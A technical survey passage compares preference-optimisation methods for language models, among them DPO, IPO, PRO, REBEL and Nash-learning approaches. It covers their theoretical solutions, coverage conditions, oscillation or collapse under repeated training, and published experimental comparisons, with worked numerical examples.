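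Pessimistic DPO adds the same penalty to DPO's loss, which corresponds to pessimism over all rewards whose DPO loss is nearly minimal, including finite ones. In the same example, with β = 1, γ = 0.1 and the DPO loss averaged over the two pairs, a and c each get 38.5%, b and d each get 1.5%, and e again gets 20%. The margin is 3.3 instead of infinite.

The penalty works this way only if its samples come from π_ref. In part of their theoretical analysis, Fisch and colleagues evaluate it on the dataset's responses instead. In the five-response example, this choice would drive e's probability to zero.

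Even with full coverage, a positive γ in either method shrinks the margins below the teacher's, or below those of ordinary DPO, so the solution is no longer the RLHF policy for the original reward.

### Proximalized preference optimisation

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the missing information to one part of DPO's loss. Since log σ(z) − log σ(−z) = z, the loss on a labelled pair splits into two terms:

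−log σ(βh) = −βh/2 − ½[log σ(βh) + log σ(−βh)].

Only the first term depends on which response won. The second acts as a regulariser that is smallest at h = 0. IPO's loss splits in the same way, into −h/τ and h², plus a constant. The two methods therefore use the labels in the same way and differ only in the regulariser.

For independent pairs from μ, the label term averages to a multiple of

−E[(p(y≻μ) − ½) log π(y)],

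which raises the probability of responses that win more than half the time. The regulariser is where unseen responses drop out. If its pairs cover every response, it is smallest only at π = π_ref. If they come from the dataset alone, it constrains only the ratios within linked groups.

But the regulariser needs no labels, so it can also cover responses outside the labelled pairs. Proximalized preference optimisation (PRO) estimates the label term from the data and applies the regulariser, with weight α, to all responses. A solution exists if α is large enough, and Guo and colleagues prove that any solution multiplies the reference probability of every unseen response by the same factor, C. Responses with above-average scores end above C times their reference probability, and those with below-average scores end below it.

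Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so PRO treats all unseen responses as one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses, so computing it takes almost no extra work. For pairwise data and a particular choice of α, the method is DPO with added ties, where each labelled response is also compared with the hyper response and each of the two is preferred half the time.

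For example, suppose a and b each have a reference probability of 1%, a was preferred to b, and all other responses make up the hyper response. With β = 1 and half of the regulariser's sampling weight on the labelled responses, a's probability rises to 1.7% and b's falls to 0.6%. The ties keep the margin finite and stop a and b from both becoming less likely.

Grouping the unseen responses prevents the loss from distinguishing between them. Guo and colleagues argue that fixing the group's total probability stops any member from growing indefinitely. This helps little with long texts, because the labelled responses have negligible probabilities and the group's total starts close to 100%. A single bad text could take nearly all of that probability without changing the total. PRO does anchor the labelled responses directly, which removes the usual sign of this problem and may remove some of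 its cause.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments with Pythia-6.9B, DPO's answers grew much longer during training and won fewer comparisons, while the length and win rate of PRO's answers stayed stable. With Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback, PRO scored 20.2% and DPO 18.4% on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2, each at its best β. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, PRO scored 29.0% and DPO 19.2%.

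### How much coverage do offline methods need?

Song and colleagues express the problem of missing responses as coverage conditions on the data, assuming Bradley-Terry preferences and responses drawn from π_ref. **Global coverage** requires that no policy in the class makes any response more than C times as likely as π_ref does. If the class is unrestricted, π_ref must therefore give every response a probability of at least 1/C. **Local coverage** applies the same limit on the likelihood ratio only to policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref.

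They prove that DPO's shortfall from the best KL-regularised score is at most proportional to C√ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its implicit reward on responses from π_ref. RLHF's bound has the same form but replaces C with the local coverage constant, which is never larger. The difference arises because a separate reward model has bounded scores. If the scores lie between −R and R, the RLHF policy's KL divergence from π_ref is at most 2R/β, so responses that only more distant policies would produce don't affect the bound.

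To show that DPO needs global coverage, Song and colleagues use an example with three responses, the third of which has zero probability under π_ref. A policy can slightly lower the probabilities of the two sampled responses, keep its implicit reward accurate to within √ε, and give the remaining probability to the third. With β = 0.1 and a reward error of only 0.01, the third response gets 9.5% of the probability. The KL divergence and the shortfall are then both infinite. They prove the same for IPO.

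Both halves of this separation are weaker for real language models. A softmax never gives a text exactly zero probability. If the third response had a reference probability of e^(−50), typical of a short summary, the extra KL penalty would amount to less than half a point of reward. The local constant can also be enormous. With R = 3 and β = 0.1, the limit on the KL divergence is 60, which allows a policy that always produces a single text whose reference probability is e^(−60). The theorem shows that RLHF's guarantee can be better, but not that it is much better in practice.

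Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps DPO's loss on the labelled pairs and adds a penalty on KL(π ‖ π_ref), estimated from the current policy's own samples. These samples need no labels or scores, but the model must generate them during training. Pessimistic DPO avoids this by sampling from π_ref in advance. On forum-post summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons and DPO won 44.4%. HyPO's KL divergence from the reference was also lower, at 49 compared with 69 for DPO.

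Kim and colleagues (2026) refine this account by analyzing how the error shrinks as data accumulate. They also assume Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy class that is linear in known features and contains the target policy. Their coverage constant, C_f, compares how much the features vary under the target policy with how much they vary under the sampling policy. In the worst case, any method that learns from comparisons of the initial policy's responses needs at least about C_f/δ² comparisons to reduce its parameter error to δ. This lower bound applies to every offline loss, so replacing DPO with IPO can't avoid it.

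If DPO instead samples and labels new pairs from the current policy in each round, it needs roughly the larger of R_θ²/δ² and C_f log(R_θ/δ) comparisons, where R_θ limits the size of the parameters. With C_f = 10,000, R_θ = 5 and δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is about 39,000 comparisons instead of a million. It needs fewer comparisons because coverage improves: each round's policy is closer to the target and produces more informative pairs. Both approaches need about C_f comparisons to get started.

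The choice of responses can matter as much as when they are generated. Kim and colleagues show that two rounds are enough, regardless of C_f, if half the responses come from a fixed distribution that varies in every feature direction. The lower bound also applies only to learning from labels, not from scores. If the rewards are exact and the policy class is linear, a limited number of sufficiently varied pairs determines the parameters, so distillation can recover the target from offline data that would leave DPO with a large error.

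However, newly sampled data aren't always more effective than a static dataset. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* reports that they were three times as effective for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. It proposes that models benefit from diverse responses early in alignment and from high-quality ones later. This fits the coverage account, since a model whose own samples vary too little may learn more from other models' responses.

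## What changes when the reference policy and the data are updated between rounds?

If each round takes the latest policy as its reference, the pull towards the original model weakens with each round. Running T exact rounds of REBEL gives the same policy as one distillation step with β = 1/(Tη). Fresh data matter because real networks don't fit the rewards exactly. When preferences form a cycle, no reward can represent them. Repeated training may then settle at an equilibrium or keep circling it, depending largely on how far the policy moves in each round.

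### Exact rounds of REBEL multiply together

In round t, REBEL samples from the current policy, π_t, and regresses margins measured from π_t on reward differences. If the fit is exact for every possible response, log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) equals ηr(y) plus a constant, so

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(ηr(y)).

This is the mirror descent update for probabilities. Gao and colleagues note that, with exact updates and bounded rewards, the average reward never falls and no single round moves the policy far.

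Starting from π_ref, T rounds multiply the weights T times:

π_T(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(Tηr(y)).

This is the best policy for r with a KL coefficient of 1/(Tη), and a single exact distillation step would also reach it. In the earlier two-response example, with η = 2, the probability of the better response rises from 40% to 83% after one round, 97% after two and 99.6% after three.

The same formula shows how fast the reward improves. Since π_T maximizes average reward minus KL(π ‖ π_ref)/(Tη), its average reward falls short of any other policy π*'s by at most KL(π* ‖ π_ref)/(Tη). If π* always gives one response whose reference probability is e^(−50), this KL divergence is 50, so with η = 1 the shortfall is at most 0.1 after 500 rounds.

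To keep the policy close to π_ref over repeated rounds, Gao and colleagues subtract γ log(π_t(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward model's score in their experiments. For summarisation they set γ = 0.05 and η = 1, so a round solved exactly would shrink every existing log-ratio by 5% before adding the new reward. After T such rounds, the policy would be optimal for the reward model's scores with a KL coefficient of γ/(1 − (1 − ηγ)^T).

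| Rounds | Effective β without the penalty | Effective β with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.054 |
| 230 | 0.004 | 0.050 |

One pass over the 117,000 training prompts in batches of 512 takes about 230 rounds. REBEL as trained therefore moves the policy towards roughly the RLHF policy with β = 0.05, whereas the published algorithm without the penalty would keep moving it towards the highest-scoring response.

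### Why fresh data matter

The choice of pairs matters when the policy class is restricted, as in Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter example with a best, a middle and a worst response. The next table shows the best response's probability over repeated rounds of reward regression with η = 0.5. Both rows use a reference updated each round, but only the first also uses new pairs drawn from the current policy.

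| Pairs | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the current policy | 33% | 42% | 53% | 65% | 77% |
| The same middle-worst pairs every round | 33% | 19% | 9% | 4% | 2% |

If only the reference policy is updated and the data stay the same, each round repeats the original error and compounds it. Sampling new pairs from the current policy corrects the error, because the regression is then most accurate on the responses that policy produces.

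### One Gauss-Newton step is a natural policy gradient

Let s(y) = ∇log π_t(y), and let δ be a small change in the network's parameters. To first order, log(π(y)/π_t(y)) is s(y)·δ, so REBEL's loss becomes an ordinary linear regression:

E[((1/η)(s(y) − s(y'))·δ − [r(y) − r(y')])²].

A Gauss-Newton step solves this linearised problem once. If both responses come from π_t, the average of s is zero and the cross-terms vanish. The smallest solution is then

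δ = ηF⁺E[r(y)s(y)], with F = E[s(y)s(y)ᵀ].

This is the natural policy gradient, the same update that approximates RLHF in a restricted class when β = 1/η is large. Gao and colleagues prove a more general version in which one response may come from another distribution. F and the gradient are then averages over both distributions, and the reward has its mean under π_t subtracted.

F is far too large to compute for a network with billions of parameters, so Gao and colleagues instead take ordinary gradient steps on the squared loss. The resulting updates match neither exact mirror descent nor the exact natural gradient.

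### A guarantee that allows for regression error

To be exact everywhere, a model would need the correct margin for every possible text, including texts that no round samples. Supervised learning can guarantee only a small average error on data like its training data, so Gao and colleagues assume that the mean squared error is at most ε on each round's pairs, with one response drawn from π_t and the other from a base distribution μ.

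Let π* be any policy to compare against, and let C be the largest value of π*(y)/μ(y). At least one of the T policies then has an average reward within

2A√(ln N/T) + √(10Cε)

of π*'s, where N is the number of possible responses and A limits the size of the fitted rewards, measured from their average under the current policy. The first term is the cost of stopping after T rounds. The second is the regression error, multiplied by how poorly μ covers π*.

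The proof uses the response from π_t to show that the fitted rewards are accurate on responses the current policy is likely to generate. If neither response came from π_t, the bound would need an additional coverage factor.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for exact updates. The first term shrinks like 1/√T instead of 1/T, the policy guaranteed to be good need not be the last one, and the bound is useless when π* often gives responses that μ rarely produces. Gao and colleagues also draw both responses from π_t in their experiments, so C can change from round to round.

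The bound is also numerically loose. For 50-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, ln N is about 541. With A = 3 and T = 230, the first term is then 9.2, more than the whole range of the fitted rewards. The proof assumes a uniform initial policy. Starting from a fine-tuned model would replace ln N with KL(π* ‖ π_ref), but if that divergence is 50, the term is still 2.8.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

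Cyclic preferences leave REBEL with no reward to regress on. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a game between two policies instead. Each player's payoff is

p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one, in which both players use the same policy:

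π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y≻π*)/τ).

This is IPO's solution with the fixed opponent μ replaced by the policy itself.

Munos and colleagues illustrate the appeal of an equilibrium with three groups of raters, who make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. The first group always prefers *b* to *a*, the second *a* to *c*, and the third *c* to *b*. Each group is indifferent within the other two pairs. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy chooses *a* and *b* 35% of the time each and *c* 30%. A Bradley-Terry reward fitted to evenly sampled pairs scores *a* slightly above the others, so a policy that maximises it always chooses *a*. This contrast is partly due to leaving out the penalty. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the RLHF policy would choose *a* 45% of the time, *c* 32% and *b* 23%.

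### Online IPO follows the self-play gradient

Calandriello and colleagues turn IPO into an online method by drawing both responses from the current policy and having a preference model judge them. They treat the sampling distribution as fixed when computing the gradient. Write w(y) = p(y≻π). By Proposition 3 of the IPO paper, the gradient of the loss is

2E[(h(y,y') − [w(y) − w(y')]/τ)(∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y'))].

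Since the average of ∇log π over responses from π is zero, the cross-terms vanish and leave

−(4/τ) E[(w(y) − τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y))) ∇log π(y)].

The expected online IPO update is the gradient of p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref), where π' is a frozen copy of π. Self-play, in which a policy learns to beat its current self, makes the same expected update at every policy. If the policy class is unrestricted, this update is zero only at the equilibrium.

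Their objectives remain different. The online IPO loss is a squared error on pairs whose distribution shifts during training, so its value needn't fall as the policy approaches the equilibrium.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gradients match on individual samples, not only on average. As with numerical rewards, the gradient on a newly sampled pair is the leave-one-out REINFORCE gradient, apart from scaling and clipping.

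### Nash-MD shares only the fixed point

Munos and colleagues' own method, Nash-MD, uses a mixture of the current and reference policies as the opponent, proportional to π(y)^(1−m) π_ref(y)^m. Nash-MD-PG, the version for neural networks, samples one response from the policy and the other from the mixture, and only the policy's response contributes to the gradient. Calandriello and colleagues' counterpart, IPO-MD, samples both responses from the mixture and applies IPO's loss.

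| Methods compared | Where the responses come from | Expected gradients | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO and self-play | Both from the current policy | Same, up to a constant factor | Same, the game's equilibrium |
| IPO-MD and Nash-MD-PG, m > 0 | Both from the mixture in IPO-MD, one in Nash-MD-PG | Different | Same |
| Online DPO and self-play | Both from the current policy | Different | Generally different |

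The claim that IPO and Nash-MD are equivalent therefore holds fully only for online IPO and Nash-MD-PG with m = 0. When m is positive, both methods average the same quantity, but one averages it over the policy's responses and the other over the mixture's. At their shared fixed point, the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty, τ/(1 − m), and the fixed point is not the original game's equilibrium.

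In a summarisation experiment, IPO-MD won 61% of comparisons with Nash-MD-PG when both used m = 0.125. But the tuned value of τ was 1.0 for IPO-MD and 0.008 for Nash-MD-PG, so the two methods had different fixed points and the result doesn't test the equivalence.

Online DPO is not linked to self-play because its gradient contains the average of σ(βh) where the self-play gradient has the KL term. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF policy is a stationary point of online DPO. Otherwise, online DPO generally doesn't stop at the equilibrium.

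Calandriello and colleagues prove that, with two responses and equal regularization coefficients, online IPO and online DPO have the same solution only if people are evenly divided between the responses. If 80% of people prefer one response, the reference policy is uniform and both coefficients are 1, online IPO chooses that response 57% of the time and online DPO chooses it 80% of the time. This two-response case is a weak test of how the methods differ, because lowering IPO's coefficient, τ, to 0.22 would remove the difference.

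### REBEL with a changing opponent

Gao and colleagues extend REBEL to general preferences by drawing a third response, y'', from the current policy. The regression target becomes

2p(y ≻ y'') − 2p(y' ≻ y''),

so on average the reward is twice the win rate against π_t. An exact round gives π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(2ηp(y≻π_t)). This is the IPO solution when π_t serves as both the opponent and the reference, and τ = 1/(2η).

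The guarantee applies to a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random for each response. The most a rival policy could gain against this mixture shrinks as T grows and ε falls, much as in the reward setting. But μ must cover every policy in the class, not only π*, because any of them could be the rival.

Using the mixture requires storing the model from every round. Using only the last model would be more convenient, but it may not approach the equilibrium when preferences are cyclic.

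### When repeated training oscillates

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse a family of procedures that solve IPO exactly in each round. The update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α) exp(p(y≻μ_t)/τ), with μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)μ_0.

Here α sets how much the reference follows the current policy, and λ is the share of the sampling distribution that comes from it. The rest comes from a fixed distribution, μ_0. Online IPO, solved fully in each round, has α = 0 and λ = 1. REBEL's extension has α = λ = 1. (Chen and colleagues write β for what is 1/τ here.)

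Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each with probability 1/2 + d, and π_ref and μ_0 are uniform. The uniform policy is then a fixed point, but Chen and colleagues prove that nearby policies move away from it and keep oscillating if

α² + d²λ²/(3τ²) > 1.

With 80% preferences, d = 0.3. The table shows the update with α = 0, λ = 1 and τ = 0.1, which makes the left side 3.

| Round | a | b | c |
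|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 17% | 43% | 40% |
| 4 | 77% | 12% | 10% |
| 5 | 13% | 2% | 86% |
| 6 | 1% | 86% | 14% |
| 7 | 85% | 14% | 1% |

Each new policy favours the response that beats the previous policy's favourite. If half the samples come from the uniform distribution, the left side falls to 0.75, and the same starting policy then returns to a probability of one third for each response.

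Chen and colleagues report that iterated DPO behaves similarly. Near the uniform policy, DPO's fitted rewards change four times as much as win rates do when the opponent changes. DPO's oscillation threshold in β is therefore four times IPO's threshold in τ. The two losses also correspond at τ = β/4 when margins are small. With α = 0 and λ = 1, 80% preferences cause oscillation when τ is below 0.17 in IPO or β is below 0.69 in DPO.

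### Smaller steps can restore convergence

Chen and colleagues recommend a smaller α for stability, and for a given τ their condition supports this. But raising α also weakens the overall pull towards π_ref. At any fixed point,

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(p(y≻μ_fixed)/(τ(1 − α))),

where μ_fixed is the sampling distribution at that point, so the effective KL coefficient is τ(1 − α). If a developer holds this product at 0.1 by raising τ along with α, the conclusion reverses. In the 80% cycle with λ = 1, the uniform policy is unstable when α is below 0.5 and stable when α is between 0.5 and 1. A reference that partly follows the policy then shortens each step without changing the destination.

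This explains why *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) proves convergence for what looks like the same procedure. The paper applies mirror descent to the KL-regularised game, which is the same as using Chen and colleagues' update with λ = 1 and a high α matched by a high τ. It proves that the last policy converges at a rate of 1/T.

Munos and colleagues get the same rate for Nash-MD, with a bound of 8/(τ²(T + 1)) on the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the last policy. In this version, the mixture weight m shrinks along with the step size, so the policies converge to the original game's equilibrium. With τ = 0.1, the bound takes about 8,000 rounds to fall to 0.1.

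Both results treat each response's probability as a free variable. For policies with shared parameters, Tiapkin and colleagues prove that online IPO's last policy converges if the KL penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy responds to its parameters. They don't establish whether this condition is necessary. In a small synthetic game, however, online IPO sometimes moved away from the equilibrium during training.

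Their remedy adds a second KL penalty, towards a recent policy, and keeps the one towards π_ref. The proof then requires no minimum for the original penalty. The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a moving average of past weights as the recent policy. With Gemma-3-4B, Nash Prox won 56% of comparisons with online IPO and 53% with online DPO. Online DPO won 53% of comparisons with online IPO, although only online IPO is designed to find the equilibrium.

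Chen and colleagues give a condition that guarantees convergence for any preferences:

α + λ‖P − ½‖/(2τ) < 1,

where P is the table of preference probabilities and the norm is its largest singular value after subtracting ½ from every entry. For the 80% cycle the norm is 0.52, so online IPO is safe when τ exceeds 0.26. With 100 responses in a strict order and no disagreement among raters, the norm is about 32 and τ would have to exceed 16. IPO could then change the odds between two responses by at most about 6%, so the condition is too cautious for most practical settings.

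### When the policy collapses onto one response

Strongly transitive preferences don't cause this kind of cycling, but they can drive the policy towards a single response. Suppose there are only two responses, a and b, and people prefer a 80% of the time. Let π_ref be uniform and τ = 0.5. The win rates of a and b differ by 0.3 against any opponent, so the final log-odds of a are 0.6/(1 − α), which grow without bound as α approaches 1.

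| Share of the reference that follows the policy, α | Final probability of a |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% |
| 1 | Approaches 100% |

Chen and colleagues prove the general result for preferences with a strict order. If α = 1, the top response's probability tends to 1, and from some round onward the policy's entropy, a measure of its spread, falls every round. If α is below 1 and λ is fixed strictly between 0 and 1, their lower bound on this probability approaches 1 as λ/(τ(1 − α)) grows. Collapse doesn't require sampling from the current policy, since the two-response result is the same for every λ.

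As in REBEL, updating the reference policy each round weakens the regularisation toward the original one. With α = 1 and Bradley-Terry preferences, T exact rounds of DPO are also equivalent to one round with β/T. With enough rounds, the policy settles on the top response. This maximises reward, but it removes variety and leaves nothing to limit the damage if the preference data are wrong.

Chen and colleagues argue that a more diverse reference can't fundamentally prevent collapse. That is true as α approaches 1, but the reference can still matter a great deal at smaller values. In the example with α = 0.9, a reference that gives *a* a probability of only 1% would lower its final probability from 99.8% to 80%.

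They also ran the update for 3,000 rounds on preference tables built from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Each table has four responses, and a randomly chosen quality, such as helpfulness, decides each comparison. Of the tables they kept, 118 contained cycles and 4,924 were strongly transitive. Raising α or λ/τ increased the average size of the oscillations on the tables with cycles and pushed entropy towards zero on the strongly transitive ones. The simulation doesn't show how often either failure occurs in practice, because the random choice of quality helps create the cycles and the simulation applies the exact formula without training a language model.

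## Do the methods behave as the theory says when they are compared?

The methods behave only partly as the theory says. In these experiments, squared losses keep margins small, reward scores help most when the preference data are skewed, and fresh data also help. But methods that should share a solution often produce quite different models, and most comparisons change several things at once. The table shows what each comparison can isolate. The 2024 experiments used models that are now several generations old, so the differences between methods matter more than the scores.

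| Comparison | What the methods share | What differs besides target or loss | Prediction it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Llama-3 | Starting model and pairs | Strength of the KL penalty | Reward gaps carry more information than labels |
| Gao and colleagues, summarisation | Starting model | Data, reward model, moving reference | DPO and RLHF share a solution |
| Fisch and colleagues | Starting model, pairs, size of the search over β or τ | A separate teacher | Finite targets prevent overfitting |
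| Agarwal and colleagues | Starting model, pairs, optimiser | Size of the target margin | Squared loss is more stable than logistic loss |
| Viano and colleagues | Starting models and pairs | Learning rate, length normalisation, amount of tuning | Ratings and labels together beat either alone |

### Labels or reward gaps on the same pairs

Gao and colleagues ran the most direct test of the target. They sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with the reward model ArmoRM, and paired the best with the worst. They trained DPO on which response won each pair, and the first round of REBEL on the size of the reward gap in the same pairs. Later rounds of REBEL sampled new responses.

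| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 22.6% | 22.3 |
| DPO | 44.9% | 41.6% | 34.0 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3% | 41.8% | 34.5 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 30.4 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7% | 48.1% | 30.0 |

AlpacaEval compares the answers with GPT-4-Turbo's, and its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers. REBEL's first round leads DPO by 3.4 points on that score but by 0.2 on the raw score. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, it leads by 0.5. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so each score has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, and Gao and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs. The reward gaps may have helped, but the effect is small.

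Changing the data mattered far more. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work by Song and colleagues in which DPO trained on UltraFeedback's original responses reaches only about 28% on the length-controlled score. Using the model's own responses and ArmoRM's labels therefore seems to add about 17 points.

This experiment also doesn't test reward regression as the theory describes it, because REBEL's first round used η = 1,000,000. A reward gap of just 0.01 then has a target margin of 10,000, which no realistic run would reach. Expanding the loss shows what happens instead:

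(h/η − d)² = d² − 2dh/η + h²/η², where d is the reward gap.

With d = 0.01, the gradient that widens the margin is only 1% weaker at h = 100 than at the start. In practice, the loss widens each pair's margin in proportion to its reward gap until the training data run out. The comparison with DPO therefore shows the effect of weighting pairs by their reward gaps, but gives little evidence about the effect of fitting those gaps.

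The fall in Arena-Hard scores after round 1 doesn't contradict the theorem that exact rounds never lower the average reward, because Arena-Hard doesn't measure the reward that REBEL maximises. Gao and colleagues suspect that overfitting to the training prompts caused the fall.

### How much of REBEL's lead comes from fresh data?

REBEL's lead over DPO is much larger on forum-post summarisation. GPT-4 preferred a 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 78.1% of the time when the model was trained with REBEL and 68.4% when it was trained with DPO. But Gao and colleagues trained DPO on a fixed preference dataset, while REBEL generated new summaries throughout training and used a reward model to score them. Other papers had reported results close to REBEL's for online reinforcement learning, with 77.6% for PPO and 77.9% for a version of REINFORCE that samples four responses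 per prompt.

For two smaller models, Gao and colleagues included iterative DPO as an intermediate case. It samples from the current policy and updates its reference as REBEL does, but it uses the reward model only to decide which response is better. Iterative DPO and REBEL used the same batch size, learning rate and number of passes over each batch.

| Method | Win rate, 1.4B model | Win rate, 2.8B model | Reward score, 2.8B | KL from the starting model, 2.8B | Reward score − 0.05 × KL, 2.8B |
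|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9% | 28.2% | −0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| DPO | 42.7% | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 | −0.82 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 | 0.97 |
| PPO | 51.7% | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 | 1.01 |
| REBEL | 55.1% | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 | 0.99 |

Moving from DPO to iterative DPO adds 4.5 points for the smaller model and 9.4 for the larger. Moving from iterative DPO to REBEL, which replaces labels with reward gaps and the logistic loss with a squared one, adds another 7.9 and 7.1. So about half of REBEL's lead over DPO comes from changes other than the target and loss.

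The last column gives the KL-regularised score, calculated from the published averages, as a test of the equivalence between DPO and RLHF. DPO used β = 0.05 and PPO used the same value for its KL coefficient, so their scores would be equal if both had reached their population solutions for the same preference data. Instead, PPO scores 1.01 and DPO scores −0.82, which is lower than the starting model's score. DPO reached a high reward score, but it moved more than twice as far from the starting model as PPO did. The 1.4-billion-parameter models show the same pattern, with PPO scoring 0.28 and DPO −1.38.

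PPO and REBEL come out almost level, as the theory predicts, because REBEL's repeated rounds also aim at roughly the RLHF policy with β = 0.05. That doesn't mean they produced the same policy, however. Gao and colleagues also trained the larger model with different values of η:

| η | Win rate | Reward score | KL | Reward score − 0.05 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55.5% | 1.37 | 10.4 | 0.85 |
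| 0.7 | 59.9% | 1.60 | 14.2 | 0.89 |
| 1.0 | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 | 0.99 |
| 2.0 | 62.5% | 1.76 | 16.9 | 0.92 |

If each round were solved exactly, η would hardly affect the final policy, because after about 230 rounds the formula in the previous section gives an effective β between 0.050 and 0.052 for all four values of η. But the KL divergence varies almost threefold, and the largest η doesn't give the largest divergence, so the rounds must have been far from exact. GPT-4 judged the policies very differently, but their KL-regularised scores vary much less than the KL divergence, because this objective is fairly flat and quite different policies can score almost equally well on it.

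The choice of η also matters more than the choice between REBEL and iterative DPO. At any of the other three values, REBEL's win rate would have been lower than iterative DPO's 63.1%.

### Distillation when length misleads

Fisch and colleagues tested whether distillation works better than DPO and IPO on skewed preference data. They trained an "oracle" reward model on human judgements of summaries, then used it to relabel every pair. The oracle labelled the longer summary as better in 61% of cases, where "longer" means at least 10% more tokens.

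They then built seven training sets of 30,000 pairs each, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. At 20%, for example, a model could learn that short summaries are better, even though the oracle tends to favour long ones. The oracle also scored the final models, so disagreements between human raters couldn't affect the results.

This design changes which pairs the model is trained on, but the labels still follow the oracle. A learner with unlimited data and full coverage could therefore recover the oracle's ranking. The experiment tests how the methods generalise from a limited, unrepresentative sample, which the population theorems don't address.

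Fisch and colleagues trained the teacher reward model for distillation on the same 30,000 preference pairs. The teacher and the policy both started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google model, so distillation had no advantage in model size or preference data. If the teacher had exactly minimised the Bradley-Terry loss with full coverage, distilling it would have produced the same policy as DPO.

In practice, the methods did not behave as the theory says. When the longer summary won in half the pairs or fewer, every version of distillation beat both DPO and IPO. When it won in 70% or 80%, distillation from a single teacher did best. At 60%, close to the rate at which the oracle naturally prefers the longer summary, Fisch and colleagues report that distillation had no significant lead over both DPO and IPO.

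This supports the idea that a separately trained teacher can regularise the policy, but it doesn't show which part of the procedure helps. The benefit could come from the teacher's finite scores, its shorter training, or the fact that it predicts a score directly instead of through the probabilities of a text generator. Adding a pessimistic penalty to DPO gave no benefit relative to distillation, which suggests that the teacher's scores themselves matter.

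An ensemble of five teachers, each trained on data with a different length bias, gave the best results on data favouring short summaries. During training, the policy tended to match teachers whose bias opposed that of its own data. A developer has to know which bias to vary to build such an ensemble. An ensemble of different checkpoints of one teacher gave no improvement.

Distillation's reported leads over DPO and IPO on these datasets are significant at the 1% level, but the error bars reflect only the sampling of test examples. Fisch and colleagues found little variation between random seeds in pilot studies, but they didn't repeat the full experiment with many seeds.

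Without an artificial bias, distillation's advantage over DPO nearly disappeared. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, each method won 48.2% of their head-to-head comparisons on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and the rest were ties. Against the starting model, distillation won 65.6% of comparisons and DPO 64.2%. The theory would predict this if both methods came close to the same solution. But two models can win equally often while giving different answers, so these results are only weak evidence that the policies are alike.

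### Logistic or squared loss

Agarwal and colleagues trained T5-large (770 million parameters) to summarise forum posts, using the same labels with different losses. They compared DPO's logistic loss with the squared loss (βh − 1)², the form of IPO that Tang and colleagues use, and also ran both losses without a reference policy. At regular intervals, Gemini 1.0 Ultra compared the summaries with the starting model's.

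DPO's logistic loss and IPO's squared loss improved the model at a similar rate at first. Performance under DPO peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while under IPO it stayed close to its peak for the rest of the 20,000 steps. The probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell under both losses, but much more sharply under DPO. At the end, the average margin was about 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO.

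These results fit the prediction that the squared loss is more stable because its curvature doesn't shrink as margins grow. However, the two runs had very different target margins. The best coefficient for the logistic loss was β = 0.1, the smallest of only three values tried (0.1, 0.5 and 1). For small margins, this loss resembles a squared loss with a target of 20. The reported squared-loss run used β = 0.5, for a target of 2. Some of its stability could therefore be because its target required a smaller change.

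That can't easily explain the whole difference. The squared loss performed about equally well at β = 0.1, where the target is 10, while DPO's margin passed 20 and kept growing. A squared loss with β = 0.05 would have matched DPO more closely, but the search didn't include that value.

The learning rate is another possible cause. It rose steadily for the first 2,000 steps and then stayed constant, so the logistic loss began to fail just as the learning rate reached its maximum. That maximum was 10⁻⁴, against 10⁻⁶ in Fisch and colleagues' experiments, though the models and optimisers may not be comparable. A lower rate might have delayed the collapse or prevented it within the same number of steps. Repeated exposure to the same labels is a less likely cause, because 2,000 steps at 32 pairs per step cover 64,000 pairs, less than one pass through the standard dataset of about 93,000.

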